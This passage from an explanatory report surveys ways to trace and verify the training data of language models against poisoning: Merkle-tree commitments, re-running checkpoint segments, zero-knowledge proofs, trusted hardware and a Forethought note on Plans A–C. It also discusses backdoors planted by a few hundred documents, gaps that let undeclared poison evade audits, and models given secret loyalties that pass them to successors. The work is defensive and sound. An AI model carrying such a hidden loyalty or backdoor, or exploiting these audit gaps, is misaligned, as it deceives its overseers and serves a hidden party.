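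A match does not prove that the document caused the answer. The model may have combined the advice about water filters with other training text about valves, and the forum comment may have had no effect. To find out, the developer would have to train a model without the comment and compare it with the original. The tool can also miss the real source if the model has paraphrased it. It would help little against Phantom Transfer, in which the poisoned answers taught a preference without openly mentioning it.

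Open training data makes some kinds of poison much easier to trace, because an outsider who suspects a particular source can check it without asking the developer. It does not make a model safe, since attackers can also read the published filters and nobody has read all the documents.

### Outside evaluators and auditors

A provider can also let a few outsiders examine its data without publishing it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. Illinois's SB 315 will require audits from 2028. Neither arrangement guarantees access to training data. Evaluators may be there only to test finished models, and auditors can check that a company followed its written procedures without examining the data itself. Customers who want to rely on either need to know whether the outsiders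 may search the data and whether they may report what they find.

Such access would make a difference. An evaluator who could search GPT-6 Astra's data could answer the question about the Pravda article in minutes.

An auditor would find reading a random sample of the data much less useful than searching it. A dataset of 10 trillion tokens holds about 10 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. If 250 of them were poisoned, an auditor who read a million documents chosen at random would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing one (1,000,000 × 250 / 10,000,000,000 = 0.025). It would be better to search for suspicious sources, check the records of who supplied each dataset, and test the filters with planted examples.

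Customers would have only the auditor's word for the results, which is better than the provider's if the auditor is independent and competent. But the auditor has to trust that the files on the provider's servers are the ones it used for training, unless the provider can prove this with the cryptographic methods in the next section.

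## Proving which data a model was trained on without publishing it

A provider that wants to prove which files it used can first commit to a training set by publishing a short string that no other set will match. It then has to show that the model came from the committed data. The first step is easy at any scale, but the second is still difficult for large language models.

### Committing to a training set

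The commitment uses the same hashes that protect single files, arranged in a Merkle tree. Suppose the training set has eight documents. The provider hashes each one to get h₁ to h₈, then joins these in pairs and hashes each pair to get h₁₂, h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈. Hashing those in pairs gives h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈, and hashing these two together gives a single hash, the root. The provider publishes only the root. Changing one letter of one document would change that document's hash and every hash above it, including the root.

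Suppose an auditor later wants to know whether document 3 was in the set. The provider hands over h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The auditor hashes the document to get h₃ and computes

h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), then h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄), then root = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈)

If the result equals the published root, document 3 was in the set. The auditor has not seen any of the other seven.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of documents adds one level. A billion is a little less than 2³⁰, so 30 hashes are enough to prove that one document is among a billion. At 32 bytes each, they take up less than a kilobyte.

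The hashes in a proof can leak a little information, because anyone who guesses the exact text of document 4 can confirm the guess with h₄. A provider with private documents should therefore add a secret random number to each one before hashing it. Proving that a document is absent takes more work. The provider can sort the documents by hash and reveal the two neighbouring hashes that the missing one would fall between. This works only without the random numbers, and it rules out only an exact copy.

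The tree can also cover a document's history. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) hash each example together with its source, licence and a record of its preprocessing, so a provider cannot later claim a better origin for it. But nothing in the tree depends on a model, so a provider could commit to a clean collection and train on a different one.

### Re-running parts of the training

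Developers routinely save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that the provider give an auditor these checkpoints, the training code, and the training data in the order it was used. The auditor chooses two checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and compares the result with the later one.

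Hardware runs differ slightly, so a repeat of the training won't exactly match the reported checkpoint. To calculate the error, the auditor divides the distance between the two by how far the weights moved. If the weights moved 10 and the repeat ends 0.3 away from the checkpoint, the error is about 0.03. The auditor accepts errors below a chosen tolerance.

Repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the original training. Choi and colleagues note that a government doing this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them combined. The auditor therefore repeats only a random sample of the run's segments. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the auditor repeats 20. If the provider secretly changed the data in 100 of the 1,000, the auditor has about an 88 per cent chance of repeating at least one of those (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the provider changed only one,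 the chance is 2 per cent.

Another test needs less computation and covers every stretch of training. Choi and colleagues found that a model briefly memorises text it has just been trained on, so it predicts that text better than comparable text held out of training. The auditor checks whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data that supposedly came just before it. With a sample of 1 per cent of the data, the researchers' new tests add about 1.3 per cent to the computation used in the original training, not counting any repeated stretches. The memorisation test exposes invented checkpoints and skipped data, but not undeclared extra data, because the auditor has no copy to test.

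A dishonest provider might also look for a second, cleaner dataset that would explain the same weights. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues compute a random seed from the hashes of all the documents and use it to set the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one document produces a completely different order, which does not fit the checkpoints. They suggest building the seed from a Merkle tree, which would tie the commitment to the run. The method does not cover reinforcement learning, where the data is not known before training starts and so cannot be hashed in advance.

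Poisoning is hard for this kind of audit to detect. In the experiments, repeating a stretch of training revealed added data, but the smallest addition tested was 5 per cent of one stretch, or about 25 million tokens. The 250 documents that planted Souly and colleagues' backdoor contained about 420,000 tokens, nearly 60 times fewer. Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. An employee who slipped 250 undeclared documents into the run would therefore probably go undetected. If an outsider planted the poison on the web, an honest provider would have committed to it along with the rest of the training data, so the auditor could search for it.

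Choi and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters on 8.8 billion tokens and also examined published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text for GPT-6 Astra, over 1,100 times as many. The auditor needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run and access to the data, weights and code. The provider must trust the auditor to keep these secret, and customers must trust the auditor's report. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

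### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it carried out a stated calculation correctly on committed inputs, without revealing those inputs. The provider expresses every operation as an equation. To prove that 7 divided by 3 rounds to 2, for example, it supplies a number r for which

2 × 7 + 3 = 2 × 3 × 2 + r, with 0 ≤ r < 6

Here r = 5 works. A false result of 3 would require r = −1, which is out of range. The provider commits to all the numbers in the calculation, and the verifier checks the equations in a combined, hidden form. A false step has a negligible chance of passing. The verifier needs to trust only the cryptography and the published description of the calculation, not the provider or an auditor.

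*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system that lets a provider prove which data it trained a model on without publishing the data. The provider publishes cryptographic commitments to its data and final weights, with a proof that training on that data produced those weights. Anyone can then propose a calculation on the data, such as a search for images resembling a particular photograph. If the provider agrees, it publishes the answer with a proof that it computed the answer from the committed data.

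The researchers tested small image classifiers and a simple film recommender. At the highest precision they measured, proving one training step on a single image took 328 seconds, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. They trained the models without producing the full set of proofs, but estimated that proving a whole training run would cost at least $282 for a model within 1 per cent of ordinary accuracy. A copyright audit of 1,020 flower pictures cost $108, or about 10 cents a picture. At that price per item, auditing a billion documents would cost about $100 million, though text would need a different calculation.

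*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls it impractical with current techniques to prove every training step of a large language model. It cites Kaizen, a system that took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image model, VGG-11. Even at that rate, proving the 18,000 training steps of Choi and colleagues' small language model one after another would take about 188 days.

Akgül and colleagues reduce the work by proving only the training of the small set of weights that LoRA adds. For each step, the provider proves that the examples came from the committed dataset and that it updated the weights by the declared procedure, then combines these proofs into one. They report 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step, and less than 0.2 seconds to check the final proof. A run of 5,000 steps would take between one and two days to prove, or less with several machines. The main results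 give the size of the added weights but not of the base model, and the preprint strays into unrelated topics such as Wi-Fi sensing, so the figures need confirmation from another group. The proof also starts from a finished base model, so it would not rule out a backdoor from pretraining.

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) avoids proving the training steps. A trusted authority, such as a hospital, signs a dataset, and the provider fine-tunes a model on it. The provider then computes a short fingerprint by multiplying the resulting weight changes by numbers derived from the signed record. It proves that the signature is valid and that it calculated the fingerprint correctly. The researchers tested this on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using 800 medical training examples.

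Namazi and colleagues' system seems to prove less than they claim. Suppose fine-tuning changes three weights by (2, −1, 3) and the derived numbers are (4, 5, 1). The fingerprint is 8 − 5 + 3 = 6. A provider that secretly trained on other data might get changes of (1, 1, 1) and a fingerprint of 10, and could also prove that calculation correct. The formal security definition counts a proof as forged only if the authority never signed the dataset's record, so it does not cover a provider that holds a properly signed dataset but trains on something else. Namazi and colleagues suggest combining their system with a proof of training such as Kaizen, which would close the gap but bring back the computation their system avoids.

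The reported proof times are also uncertain. One table gives 0.8 to 1.5 seconds, depending on the number of layers, another gives exactly the same times for one, two and three datasets, and a third gives 122 seconds.

Liang and colleagues' system proves how a model performs, but not what it was trained on. The provider commits to the model's weights before an auditor chooses the test texts, then proves that model's score on them. The provider therefore cannot prepare the model for those texts or substitute another model. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The system would help an auditor who doubts that the model being tested is the committed one, but to find a backdoor, the auditor would still have to guess its trigger.

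### Hardware that signs what it ran

The provider can also train inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip designed to stop even the machine's owner from altering the program or reading its secrets. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that this hardware can issue a certificate that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input. For training, the certificate could contain the root of the Merkle tree, a hash of the training program and a hash of the final weights, all signed with a key held in the chip.

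This should add much less work than a zero-knowledge proof because the chip records the training as it happens instead of turning each operation into equations. But the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key. Namazi and colleagues point out that these environments are still vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from things like timing or power use.

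Akgül and colleagues argue that protected hardware alone cannot prove which data a provider used. The proof also depends on what the training program records. If the program hashes every document as it reads it, and has no other way to receive data, the hardware's certificate covers the data. At frontier scale, many chips would each have to sign for their part of the run, and the verifier would have to check that the parts fit together.

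| Method | What it can show | Whom the customer must trust | Main obstacle at frontier scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running samples | The declared data accounts for most of the training | An auditor who sees the data and weights | Misses small additions; does not cover reinforcement learning |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | The committed data and declared procedure produced the weights | Nobody, if the cryptography is sound | The cost of proving each step |
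| Zero-knowledge proof of LoRA fine-tuning | The committed examples produced the added weights | Whoever made the base model | Does not cover pretraining |
| Signed hardware records | A stated program read the committed data and produced the weights | The chip's manufacturer | Linking the records of many chips |

### Tests for one's own documents

Authors and publishers often want to know whether a model trained on their work. They can use membership inference, which looks for signs of memorisation, such as the model predicting a text unusually well. Liang and colleagues' system could prove the result of this measurement for a closed model. But Akgül and colleagues cite research finding that such tests can neither reliably confirm nor rule out the use of a given record, especially in large models, and see this as a reason to make providers commit to their data beforehand.

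Even with a perfect test, an owner could only learn whether a model was trained on a document the owner already has. Someone investigating poisoning usually doesn't have the poisoned document, and a negative result for one document leaves billions of others untested. The test is useful against poisoning only when somebody already suspects a particular text, as with the Pravda articles.

### Known data can still be poisoned

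These methods can establish which data a provider used, but none can show that the data was clean. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues state that ZkAudit does not protect against data poisoning. Allen and colleagues make the same distinction about programs that fetch information from the web, where trusted hardware can prove which site a weather report came from but not that the report is accurate.

Somebody therefore still has to examine the committed data. The commitment makes that examination more useful, because the provider cannot show the auditor a cleaned copy. Because the commitment lasts, an auditor can still search the original training set if researchers discover a poisoning campaign two years after a model's release. If the provider has since removed or altered any documents, the data will no longer match the root.

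ZkAudit's design suggests that a provider could prove some facts about its training data without publishing it. A customer could ask how many documents came from domains on a published list, and the provider could prove the answer. The provider could also run a poison filter and prove how many documents it flagged. Customers could interpret that count only if they knew how well the filter recognises poison, and no filter did so reliably in the Phantom Transfer experiments.

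### Keeping a record of all the training data

A company may want a tamper-proof record for its own protection, even if it never proves anything to customers. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, makes this case for future models. Its author worries about secret loyalties, where an attacker trains a model to serve one person's interests while hiding this from everyone else. The attacker could be a foreign government, an employee or another AI system. The author thinks such attacks could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research, because a model with a secret loyalty could then pass it on to its successors.

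The note compares three levels of security:

| | Prevents anyone from swapping the deployed model or its prompt | Audits the trained model | Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | Not reliably | Yes | No |

Under Plan C, an attacker can replace the deployed model with a disloyal one without poisoning any data. Plan B prevents this, but the attacker can still add unrecorded data, and the defenders have to find an unknown trigger in the finished model. The author expects Plan B to be insufficient in the end. Under Plan A, poisoned data has to enter through the record, so the defenders can filter it before training or save it to guide their audits afterwards. The author therefore believes that Plan A gives defenders a strong advantage.

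The evidence for that advantage is mixed. Auditors with the training data and weights succeeded in the experiment by Marks and colleagues, but having all the data was not enough against Phantom Transfer. The author recognises that poison can look harmless, and suggests that an attacker with access to a half-trained model could create such data to change that model. In response, the author proposes admitting data generated during training only if the company has tracked and vetted its origin. An attacker who can repeatedly test poison against the company's filter might also get past it, so the author suggests restricting who knows how the filter works.

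Forethought labels the document a rough research note and expresses limited confidence in its methods and conclusions. The author suspects that frontier companies are now at Plan C, but thinks Plan A is more likely than not to be in place by the time the danger is serious, because AI will have made the engineering easier. The author would put about 55 per cent of the additional research effort into Plan B, 40 into Plan A and 5 into Plan C, since a company might build very capable systems before it has the records.

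EleutherAI has published a record of this kind for its small Pythia models, releasing the exact order of their training data along with their checkpoints, which is why Choi and colleagues could test their method on them. A company with private data could instead keep its log secret and deposit a new Merkle root with an outside organisation each day. An employee who later altered the log could not make it match the deposited roots. To catch data that bypassed the log, the company would still need repeated training or signed hardware records. A company can't reconstruct a reliable log after training, so if research shows that defenders need one, companies may have to start building the system well before the risk emerges.
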